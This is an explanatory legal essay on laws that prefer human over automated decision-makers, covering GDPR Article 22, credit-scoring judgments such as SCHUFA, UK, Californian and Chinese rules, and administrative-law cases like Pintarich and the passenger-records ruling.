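# Legal Preferences for Human over Automated Decision-Makers, and Whether They Last as Automation Spreads

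## The forms a legal preference for humans takes

Many legal systems treat a decision about a person differently depending on whether a human or a computer program made it. Some laws let only a judge pass sentence. Others allow software to decide but give the person affected a way to reach a human. A human preference rule is a legal rule that requires a human decider or treats a decision more favourably because a human made it. Such rules mostly concern automated decisions, which are outcomes that software produces in particular cases, whether or not a person signs them off. Protection usually applies only to solely automated decisions, in which no person plays a real part.

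Consumer credit shows how the rules differ. Suppose a woman applies for a loan through her bank's website. Software scores the application from her income, debts and payment history, and the site displays a refusal within seconds, before anyone at the bank has read the file. European lawmakers have long had such cases in mind. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), an analysis of the early European rules, quotes the European Commission discussing the issue in 1992. The Commission did not object to a bank granting loans on the score alone, but if the score was negative, it wanted the bank to protect the applicant, for example by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

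### Five rules for one refused loan

A reserved decision is one that only a human may legally take. If the legislature reserved loan refusals to loan officers, the message on the website would have no legal effect, even if the applicant invoked no right, and she would still be waiting for her answer. The legislature must choose in advance which decisions to reserve, and the bank must employ people to take them. Reserved decisions usually belong to judges, officials or doctors rather than loan officers.

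A default prohibition bans solely automated decisions unless a listed exception applies. The best-known candidate is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, interprets it as a protection that the applicant does not have to assert and can waive only by explicit consent. On this reading, the responsibility here too falls on the bank, which must check whether an exception applies before it switches the system on. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide for the public, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: express consent, necessity for the performance of a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. A bank that fits one of them may automate the refusal, but it must then provide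 safeguards. These may include a right to human intervention, which is a good deal weaker than a ban because the applicant has to ask for it.

Under a right to opt out, software makes the decision unless the person objects. The applicant would have to tell the bank, before it decides, that she wants a person to handle her file, and the bank would have to keep staff available to do so. She can do this only if she knows that software is about to decide, so California's privacy regulator requires notice as well as a choice. Min explains in *The ADM moment* that on 1 January 2027 the state begins enforcing regulations on businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions. These businesses must give notice before using the technology, offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human, and explain the outcome.

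Some laws let a person request human review after a refusal. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) provides for this in consumer credit. If a bank's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant may obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give her view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. If the bank rejects her, it must inform her without delay, disclose the automated processing, and tell her about her right to a human assessment and how to contest the result.

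Colorado's legislature chose a similar form in May 2026, in an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers financial and lending services, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its AI law* (2026). Under the act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a company has 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe in plain language the part its software played. The consumer may request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but under either law the refusal stands unless she asks.

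Human oversight, finally, is supervision of a system by people who can step in but need not approve each decision. The duty falls on firms, here the bank, which has to find and equip the supervisors. The applicant gains least from it directly, because a supervisor may watch error reports, and may even correct the scoring model, without ever opening her file. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act imposes such a duty for systems it classes as high-risk. While the Act was still a proposal, GRIP, a compliance news service, noted that this class included systems for evaluating creditworthiness.

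*The right to human decision*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguishes three versions of the right: to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of AI decision-making in favour of a human, and to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision. These correspond to human review on request, the opt-out and the reserved decision. The list has no separate category for a ban with exceptions, and it does not include oversight, which is a duty on the firm and gives the applicant no claim of her own.

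Real statutes are also harder to classify than hypothetical ones. The December 2023 essay *From digital rights to international human rights*, by the international lawyer Shany, treats Article 22 as an opt-out rule, while Helbing treats it as a ban. If the applicant never objects, the bank has done nothing wrong under Shany's reading but may have broken the law under Helbing's.

### Human in the loop and human oversight

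Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish human oversight from having a human in the loop by what causes the decision. With a human in the loop, the process cannot produce an effective decision until a person makes or approves it. Under human oversight, the process runs to its end by default, but a supervisor can stop it, change it or override the result. A loan officer is in the loop if the bank's refusal goes out only after the officer confirms it, and is a supervisor if it goes out at midnight unless the officer stops it. An established scale of automation levels puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, but Baum and Laux regard the difference as one of kind, not degree.

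Their test concerns only causation. An officer who confirms every refusal unread still counts as a human in the loop if no refusal takes effect without the sign-off. Two other terms describe whether the officer contributes any judgment. Nominal review, often called rubber-stamping, is human sign-off without real scrutiny. Meaningful human involvement is participation by a person who has the authority, knowledge, information and time to change the result.

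For supervisors, timing matters a great deal. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who can intervene while the system is running, people who read its logs every day or week, and people who set limits on it beforehand. If the software refuses an application, only a supervisor who can act before the refusal takes effect can rescue it. Someone who reads the logs can help later applicants, and someone who sets the limits might, for instance, forbid the software to refuse anyone whose score is close to the cut-off. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, wants the law to pay more attention to such arrangements, which he describes as involvement before, after and above the loop. Human review on request also lets a person intervene, but the refused applicant has to ask for it, and she may not know that she can.

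### The reasons usually given

Four reasons recur in the debates.

The argument from accuracy is that a person can catch a mistake that software would miss. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because of an automated background check, until someone checked and found that it had flagged her in error. The argument from dignity is that people are demeaned when a machine judges them by their "data shadow", the Commission's phrase in 1990 for the profile that institutions hold on a person. The argument from accountability is that someone must answer for the outcome, and the Commission worried in 1992 that human decision-makers would give up that responsibility by deferring to results that looked objective. The argument from reason-giving is that people should hear the reasons for a decision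 from someone who can defend them and listen to a reply.

Huq and Adam-Prassl both doubt that reasons like these can carry a general right to a human decision.

### From the French data law to the GDPR

The oldest line of rules starts in France with *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978). Under Section 2, a court appraising someone's conduct could not base its decision on any automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private firms could use such a profile but could not rely on it solely. The word "solely" has stayed in the European rules ever since, and much of the later argument is about when a decision falls outside it. Section 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the data and the logic behind a result.

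Few countries followed at first; Bygrave names Portugal (1991) and Spain (1992). The idea spread through the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), the first EU-wide data protection law. Its Article 15 required member states to grant everyone a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based on processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

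The directive's exception for contracts would cover the loan. The bank could grant the applicant's request by software alone, but to refuse it that way, the bank needed suitable measures to protect her interests, such as a chance to put her point of view. Article 15 also let national legislators choose how the right would work, and as Bygrave recounts, they chose differently. Of the five forms, Norway adopted a right that people could exercise if they wished, and Belgium adopted a prohibition.

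The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 to replace the directive. It has applied since May 2018 without the need for national legislation, and breaches can bring large fines. Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, keeps the core of Article 15 and the word "solely". It no longer requires the processing to evaluate personal aspects, which widens the rule, but it adds explicit consent to the exceptions, which may narrow it.

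### How far the idea has travelled

In 2000 Bygrave could still describe the principle as largely European. The EU's new data-transfer agreement with the United States left it out, and legislators elsewhere had shown little willingness to adopt it. Support has since spread well beyond Europe. The ICML paper names the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision, and estimates that the endorsing bodies have jurisdiction over most of the world's population.

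Many of these endorsements appear in AI ethics guidelines, which a refused applicant cannot enforce. Fewer of the texts are binding. Shany points to China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, consumer data laws in several US states, and an African Union convention on cyber security and personal data that entered into force in June 2023 with 15 states as parties. When Shany wrote, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed to enter into force. Some of these texts ban certain decisions, some let people opt out and some provide an appeal.

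### Two kinds of persistence

A preference for human decision-makers can last in statute, in practice, or in both. Evidence about whether it lasts in one is poor evidence about whether it lasts in the other.

A rule may remain law for some decisions and lapse for others. French law still forbids judges to base an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated personality profiling. But it now generally exempts individual administrative decisions from its prohibition on automated decisions, unless they involve special categories of personal data, according to activeMind.legal's *Automated decision-making under French data protection law*. A rule may also exist at one level of government and be missing at another. The EU's consumer credit rules took effect on 20 November 2026, Πιτσιλλούδης (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency in *Κανόνες της ΕΕ ενισχύουν την προστασία των καταναλωτών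 στις πιστώσεις*. Seven weeks earlier, the Commission was still calling on Cyprus and 15 other member states to write the credit directive fully into national law, according to the same agency's Κωστάκη (2026) in *Αιτιολογημένη γνώμη κατά Κύπρου και 15 κ-μ για μη κοινοποίηση μεταφοράς οδηγίας*.

It is harder to observe how these rules work in practice, and early evidence is limited. Huq concludes that the French law of 1978 and the national laws under Article 15 had little effect. He found only one German decision that touched on the Article 15 right, and it put credit scoring outside the rule. Bygrave had called that right a "house of cards" because it applied only if several conditions were all met. Enforcement can still come late, however. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links a fine of €825 million against Uber, the ride-hailing company, to automated decisions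 under Article 22. A fine of that size shows that the rule has force, but also that a large firm had let software make decisions despite it.

Each of the five forms can fail to preserve human judgment, though at different points. Under a reserved decision or a default prohibition, a loan officer may sign whatever the software proposes. With an opt-out or a right to review, applicants may never use it, so the software decides every case even though the bank fully complies with the law. Under oversight, supervisors may never override the system, that is, replace its output with a different result. The ICML paper adds that the line between a human and an AI decision is already unclear, and that hybrid deciders will blur it further.

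A count of statutes would miss all of this. It would be more informative to measure the share of refused applicants who ask for a person, how long the reviewer spends on each file, and how often the decision changes. These figures could also show the opposite case, in which a bank keeps its loan officers after the legal duty has ended because its customers prefer them.

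## When the rules apply: how laws define an automated decision

Software can refuse a loan without triggering any of the rules on automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR protects the applicant only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly serious effects on her. Lawmakers in the United Kingdom, California and China set comparable conditions in different words. The wording matters most when a person is involved between the software's output and the result.

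### The text of Article 22

Paragraph 1 protects people from any decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict whether she will repay a debt.

Paragraph 2 contains the three exceptions, for contract, law and consent. The contract exception covers a decision "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract" between the person and the firm. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, and consent must be explicit. Under paragraph 3, a firm that relies on contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express her point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Under paragraph 4, even a decision that fits an exception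 may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with safeguards in either case.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed substantial changes to these provisions. The changes still needed legislative approval when the marketing news site PPC Land reported on them.

### Is there a decision?

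A credit score is less obviously a decision than a refusal is. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, argued that its scores were evidence that others used to decide, not decisions themselves. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* judgment.

The dispute began in July 2018, when a woman known as OQ applied to TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and it turned her down. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection regulator in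 Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU answered yes, finding that all three conditions were met. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble mentions that a decision "may include a measure", which the Court took to mean the word is broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. The automation condition was met because no one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. On the effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. A score with such a "determining role" affects the applicant significantly, so producing it counts as a decision in itself under Article 22.

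The Court reasoned this way because it was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, because in law it had decided nothing. The bank would owe her one but generally could not give it, because it did not know how the agency had arrived at the number. The Court saw a risk that firms would circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work in this way.

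The judgment also settled whether Article 22 is a ban or an opt-out. The Court described it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. This confirms Helbing's reading and makes Shany's untenable in EU law.

The judgment also changed the role of the bank's staff in the test. To decide whether the processing was solely automated, the Court looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at who at the bank had signed the refusal. The bank's employees matter to SCHUFA's position only as evidence of how closely the bank follows the score.

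In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, question the judgment's premise. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to decide on the score alone. They argue that a score falls outside Article 22 if the lender gives significant weight to other factors, and that the judgment leaves it unclear when a score is covered.

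When OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, TeamBank similarly argued that the score was one factor among many, alongside income and existing debts. PPC Land reported that on 19 November 2025 the court found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient, whether or not other factors had also affected the outcome. The judges inferred that the score must carry substantial weight because TeamBank requested one for every application, from a model built around its own history of defaults. This is a stricter standard for agencies than "almost all cases" would suggest, but it comes from one regional court, which allowed an appeal.

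The Austrian data protection authority had applied the CJEU's ruling two months earlier, in a case that the German blog datenschutz notizen describes. A consumer applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The authority reconstructed the process, found that no human was involved, and identified two automated decisions: the supplier's rejection and the score from KSV1870, a credit agency. The supplier could use the contract exception because it was deciding whether to enter into a contract with the consumer. It kept its automated process, though the authority reprimanded it for explaining the process badly. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no consent and no authorising law, so the authority prohibited it from scoring the consumer for automated decisions without the consumer's consent.

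Agencies may not be able to rely much on consent to avoid the rules. Someone who withholds it will probably not get the loan, and Boardman and Lölfing point out that consent under that kind of pressure is not freely given and so not valid.

The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts because the CJEU delivered it after the UK had left the EU. The UK's data protection regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed the same question in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The draft defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A credit score could well fit that definition. The draft excludes systems that only apply a simple rule that a human has set, such as a payment terminal that rejects the types of card a shop has chosen not to accept.

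### Is it automated enough?

The GDPR does not define "solely." Guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018 partly clarify the term by requiring that human involvement be more than a token gesture and that the person involved have the authority and competence to change the decision.

British lawmakers have written a similar idea into statute. In the UK's version of the GDPR, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The ICO explains that this is because profiling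 is often so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge its result.

The statute does not define "meaningful". A government minister may define it by regulation for particular kinds of case, and the ICO proposed criteria in its draft guidance. Under the draft, the reviewer should be trained to understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion to change the outcome. This review must happen for every decision before the firm applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. These criteria remain provisional. The regulator's consultation closed in May 2026, and on 13 November its successor, the Information Commission's Office, still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026).

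California's rules on automated decisions cover technology that "uses computation to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025). A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA, issued these rules as part of its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

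*New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*, by the law firm Wyrick Robbins, sets out the definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The firm finds other parts of the definition confusing. It cannot tell how "replace" differs from "substantially replace", and it wonders whether software that has run a process from the start "replaces" anything, since no human ever made those decisions.

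China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, sets different thresholds for different protections. Article 73 defines automated decision-making as the use of computer programs to automatically analyse or assess someone's behaviour, interests, finances, health or credit, and to make a decision. Under Article 24, any firm that uses automated decision-making must make the process transparent and the results fair. If a decision has a major influence on a person's rights and interests, the person may demand an explanation and may refuse to let the firm decide solely by automated means. The word "solely" appears only in the right to refuse, so a firm that adds a human reviewer may remove that right but still owe an explanation.

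### Is the effect serious enough?

The EU and the UK use an open standard that covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Decisions on benefits, visas, taxes and fines have legal effects. The preamble to the GDPR gives two examples of decisions the rule should cover: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The UK regulator, the ICO, thinks a video service's recommendations are less likely to affect anyone significantly. But the same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another, so in its draft guidance the ICO tells firms to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can separate the two groups.

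California uses a closed list to define a significant decision, which is one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Wyrick Robbins notes that the definition expressly excludes advertising. A list is easier for firms to apply, but it leaves some decisions out. For example, the CJEU's second important case on credit scoring concerned a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month, and phone contracts are not on California's list.

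China's phrase, a "major influence" on rights and interests, is an open standard like the European one.

### What the firm must then explain

The phone contract case is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian operator refused CK a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Article 15 of the GDPR guarantees at least for decisions under Article 22. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good, despite the refusal.

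The Vienna court that had to enforce the ruling appointed an expert to work out what information CK should receive. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, CK's value on each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form that she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be concise or intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. It linked these requirements to Article 22(3), because people who do not know the reasons for a decision cannot effectively use their right to contest it.

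A firm that invokes trade secrets must still hand the information to the regulator or the court, which balances the interests case by case. The Court found that the GDPR does not permit an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The Wiesbaden court applied these principles to OQ's case. SCHUFA must identify the kinds of data it used, rank them by their influence on her score, and explain why 85.96% counted as high risk, but it does not have to disclose its formulas, PPC Land reports. The ruling came more than seven years after the bank refused the loan. Regulators can act faster. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate answers to people whose credit card applications its software had rejected, according to datenschutz notizen.

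### One score, one cut-off and one clerk

In a variation on the earlier loan example, an outside agency scores the woman who applied on her bank's website. The bank refuses everyone who scores below 600 points. A clerk confirms each refusal before it goes out and signs 200 files in an eight-hour day, an average of 2.4 minutes per file.

The clerk's effect depends heavily on whether the bank treats the cut-off as a binding rule or a guideline. Under a binding rule, she cannot approve anyone below 600, however carefully she reads, while a guideline allows her to do so if she has the time and the information.

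In the EU, the bank and the agency must be assessed separately. If the clerk signs the refusal without reading the file, or may not depart from the cut-off, the bank's decision is solely automated. The bank must then rely on an exception, probably the one for contracts, and offer the safeguards. If the clerk studies the file and is free to approve the loan, Article 22 does not apply to the bank, but it may still apply to the agency. If she reads every file carefully and still refuses nearly everyone below 600, the score keeps its determining role, and the agency has made an automated decision for which it may have no exception. The agency falls outside the rule only if the bank often departs from the score, and the CJEU gave no figure for how often.

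Under the UK rules, the bank might argue that its cut-off is a simple rule set by a human, like the list of accepted payment cards. The argument is weak because the cut-off applies to a score that evaluates the applicant. The ICO treats a lettings platform that assesses would-be tenants in a similar way as making a decision, and it does not count designing a system as human involvement. The bank must therefore rely on the clerk's review. Leiu expects the test to be whether the human can genuinely alter the outcome, not how many cases there are, so the clerk's workload does not settle the question on its own. But a binding cut-off prevents her from altering the outcome, and a score that consists entirely of profiling makes it harder to show that two minutes of reading amounted to a review. If the bank fails the test, it may still automate the refusal as long as it uses no sensitive data. It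 must tell the applicant about the decision, let the applicant make representations and contest it, and provide access to a human. Whether the agency has also made a decision is an open question in the UK.

The clerk would likewise fail California's test of human involvement if the cut-off is binding, because she lacks authority to change the decision, or if she signs without reading, because she has not analysed anything. But the test may not apply to this loan. Wyrick Robbins explains that California's privacy statute does not apply to personal information covered by the federal law on financial privacy, or to credit agencies' activities under the federal law on credit reporting. A loan decision that uses only such information is outside the state's rules with or without a clerk. A clerk would matter more to, for example, an employer that scores job applicants from their own application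 forms.

Article 24 of China's law lets the applicant refuse a solely automated decision, but she has to invoke that right. The article does not specify how much a human must do. Under a literal reading, the clerk's signature might be enough to defeat the right, though a court could also decide that no human made the decision if the clerk never read the file. The applicant would have a stronger claim to an explanation, because that right does not require the decision to be "solely" automated.

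### What a signature is worth

Firms have much to gain from avoiding these rules. In the EU, a bank whose refusals are not solely automated needs no exception under Article 22 and owes applicants no human intervention under it, and Article 15 no longer guarantees them an explanation. Real human review is an expensive way to avoid the rules. If a careful reading takes 20 minutes, a clerk can review 24 files in an eight-hour day, so the bank needs more than eight clerks to review the 200 files that one clerk could sign without careful reading. To an outsider, careful review and routine signing look much the same, because every file is signed either way.

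The law firm Wyrick Robbins already suggests that businesses consider adding human review to technology-assisted decisions to avoid triggering California's definition of an automated decision. The advice is lawful, and a firm that follows it by hiring competent reviewers does what the regulations encourage. But firms may add the human to avoid the rule, and then they have little reason to pay for more scrutiny than the definition requires.

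Some firms get the classification wrong without any such plan. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realizing it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* adds that many had described their tools as support for human decision-makers, when there was often no meaningful human involvement. The sample is small, and the finding is evidence more of misunderstanding than of evasion. Still, an employer that believes a person is making the decisions has no reason to offer candidates the safeguards.

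A firm's incentive to add a nominal reviewer depends on what the law imposes on solely automated decisions. A British bank that uses no sensitive data faces required safeguards rather than a ban, so it gains less from a nominal reviewer than an EU bank does. Legislators can also weaken the incentive by covering decisions that involve a human. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the older Colorado Privacy Act covers "human reviewed" and "human involved" automated processing as well as the solely automated kind. A firm there therefore does not escape the statute merely by adding a reviewer.

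In the EU, the clerks who could take a credit agency outside Article 22 work for the lenders that buy its scores. The agency can require those lenders by contract to consider other factors. If the Wiesbaden court's approach prevails, such a clause will be of little use to an agency whose lenders still rely heavily on the score.

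## Why judges and officials are expected to decide in person

A tax officer or a disability agency has only the powers that a statute gives to that office, whereas a bank may lend to whom it likes within the limits of data and credit law. Courts therefore had reasons to ask who made an official decision long before automation was a concern, and they developed the relevant doctrines to control human officials. These doctrines apply to welcome decisions as well as harmful ones, and most do not depend on whether a decision was solely automated.

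### Power that an official may not hand on

An official to whom the legislature gives a power must exercise it herself unless the law lets her delegate it. The legislature chose that officeholder and can hold her to account, and an unauthorised transfer would override that choice. But no minister can sign every permit, so many statutes allow delegation, and since the *Carltona* case of 1943 English courts have accepted that a civil servant may decide in a minister's name. In either case, a person has traditionally still made the decision.

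In Australia, whether software needs express legislative authority depends on what it does. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, the federal drafting office, states that a system needs this authority if it makes an administrative decision under legislation itself. The Australian Government's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) to a disability bill states that a program that only helps an official generally does not. Such a program may do the calculations or recommend an outcome, but the official formally keeps the power to decide, even if she accepts every recommendation.

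Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that American administrative law can accommodate far more automation than this. An official who fines a company for storing perishable food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Coglianese thinks agencies could justify machine-learning systems in much the same way, by stating their objective and validating their results. Such systems also need a mathematical goal, which is more exact than the "intelligible principle" that American courts look for when Congress delegates power to an agency. They may also follow instructions more faithfully than thousands of officials do.

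Comparing software to a thermometer works well for measurement. A thermometer only measures the temperature, and an official still decides whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. If software makes those decisions too, it does the part of the job that the statute gave to the official.

### Whether a decision needs a mind

In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent Joseph Pintarich a letter that the officer responsible had not read. Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and A$335,000 was interest. His accountant had asked the office to cancel all the interest. The officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the matter with both men and then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure"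 as including interest. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter in lending him the money, and he paid in full on the last day.

The tax office later told Pintarich that it had issued the letter in error. In May 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest. He went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power in 2014 to cancel the interest and could not use it again.

Pintarich lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have more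 time to pay. He had reached no view on the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much, so no one had decided to cancel it, despite the letter's wording.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the majority had taken a description of how people usually decide and turned it into a requirement. The description came from a refugee case about when a tribunal's decision became final, in which no one doubted that the tribunal member had reached a conclusion. Kerr would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had authority, was dealing with the request assigned to him, and meant to send a letter. Kerr saw no difference between this case and one in which an officer dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without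 reading it. If officials could disown such letters by pointing to what they had privately thought, no one, including the bank, could rely on them. Kerr added that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when government departments already use automated systems to decide in bulk.

On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success (Tax Institute, 2018), which left the majority's test in place.

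*Pintarich* is an awkward precedent for using the law to protect people from machines, because requiring a human mind helped the agency and deprived the taxpayer of the benefit of a promise he had acted on. The process was only partly automated, since Celantano chose the template and entered the data. Both sides also assumed that the power to cancel interest required a decision. But if the same reasoning applied to a system that ran without any official, its outputs might not be decisions at all. Favourable outputs would then bind nobody, and unfavourable ones might escape review under the federal statute that allows people to challenge administrative "decisions" in court. For this reason, *Deliberation and automation*, a journal article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision". The judgment led Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*,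 to ask how far the traditional doctrines still suit the digital age.

### Discretion and the case nobody foresaw

Many statutes say that an official "may" do something, which leaves her a choice between lawful outcomes. She can adopt a policy to keep her choices consistent, but in English law, and in systems derived from it, she must still consider each case individually. In *British Oxygen* (1971), the House of Lords said that an authority with a policy must still listen to anyone who has something new to say. Software that applies fixed criteria cannot do this when the form has no field for the new fact.

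Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, sets a similar limit. An authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is the freedom to choose the outcome, such as whether to order an owner to demolish a shed built without permission. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether the legal conditions for a decision are met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

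Section 35a is weaker than it looks, because it is an ordinary statute and the legislature can depart from it in another one. It also covers only fully automated acts, so it does not apply when an official signs a computer's proposal. Under a separate rule in German tax law, tax offices may assess a return entirely by computer unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can supply that reason by writing in a designated free-text field on the return. This solves the problem of the missing field with fairly little work for officials, because the computer still handles the standard cases.

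French law lets authorities make administrative decisions by algorithm alone under certain conditions, but it does not let them decide administrative appeals that way. More than sixty senators challenged this general exemption from the French ban on automated decisions, and the Constitutional Council upheld it in June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC) because of the safeguards attached. An authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing protected secrets, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person affected must also be able to appeal within the administration.

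The Council then added its own condition that the authority must keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to her. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision. The ruling does not forbid machine learning as such, and an authority could argue that it may train a model, test it, approve it and freeze it before use. It would still have to explain the frozen model's results in detail, which is hard to do for a complex model.

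### Airline passengers and the five in six

The CJEU addressed both concerns, individual examination and self-revising rules, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the national law implementing an EU directive on passenger name records, the data that travellers give when they book flights. Under the directive, a police unit in each member state checks these records against databases and against "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must then review each match individually before the unit passes it on.

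The Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly, and treated human review as one of the reasons the system could be lawful at all. Review mattered because the automated matches were often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found errors for at least five of every six people the system identified. Without review, the unit would have reported all six to the police or border authorities. The Court also told member states to set clear criteria for reviewers, including checks against discrimination, and said that authorities should prefer the reviewer's result to the automated one where appropriate.

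The Court read "pre-determined" to exclude self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention and review. It also reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, the reviewer cannot properly check it and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court. The exclusion therefore protects the human review.

Better methods of explaining a model's output would weaken this argument, but they would not answer the other objection, that the criteria must be fixed before anyone applies them to a passenger.

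### How legislatures permit automation anyway

A statute can override all these doctrines, and in Australia the usual method is a legal fiction. A clause lets an agency use a computer program and treats the program's decision as that of a named officeholder. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells departments to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The fiction solves the delegation problem because, in law, the power stays with the officeholder. It also avoids the *Pintarich* problem, since nobody needs to look for a mental process if Parliament has declared that there was a decision.

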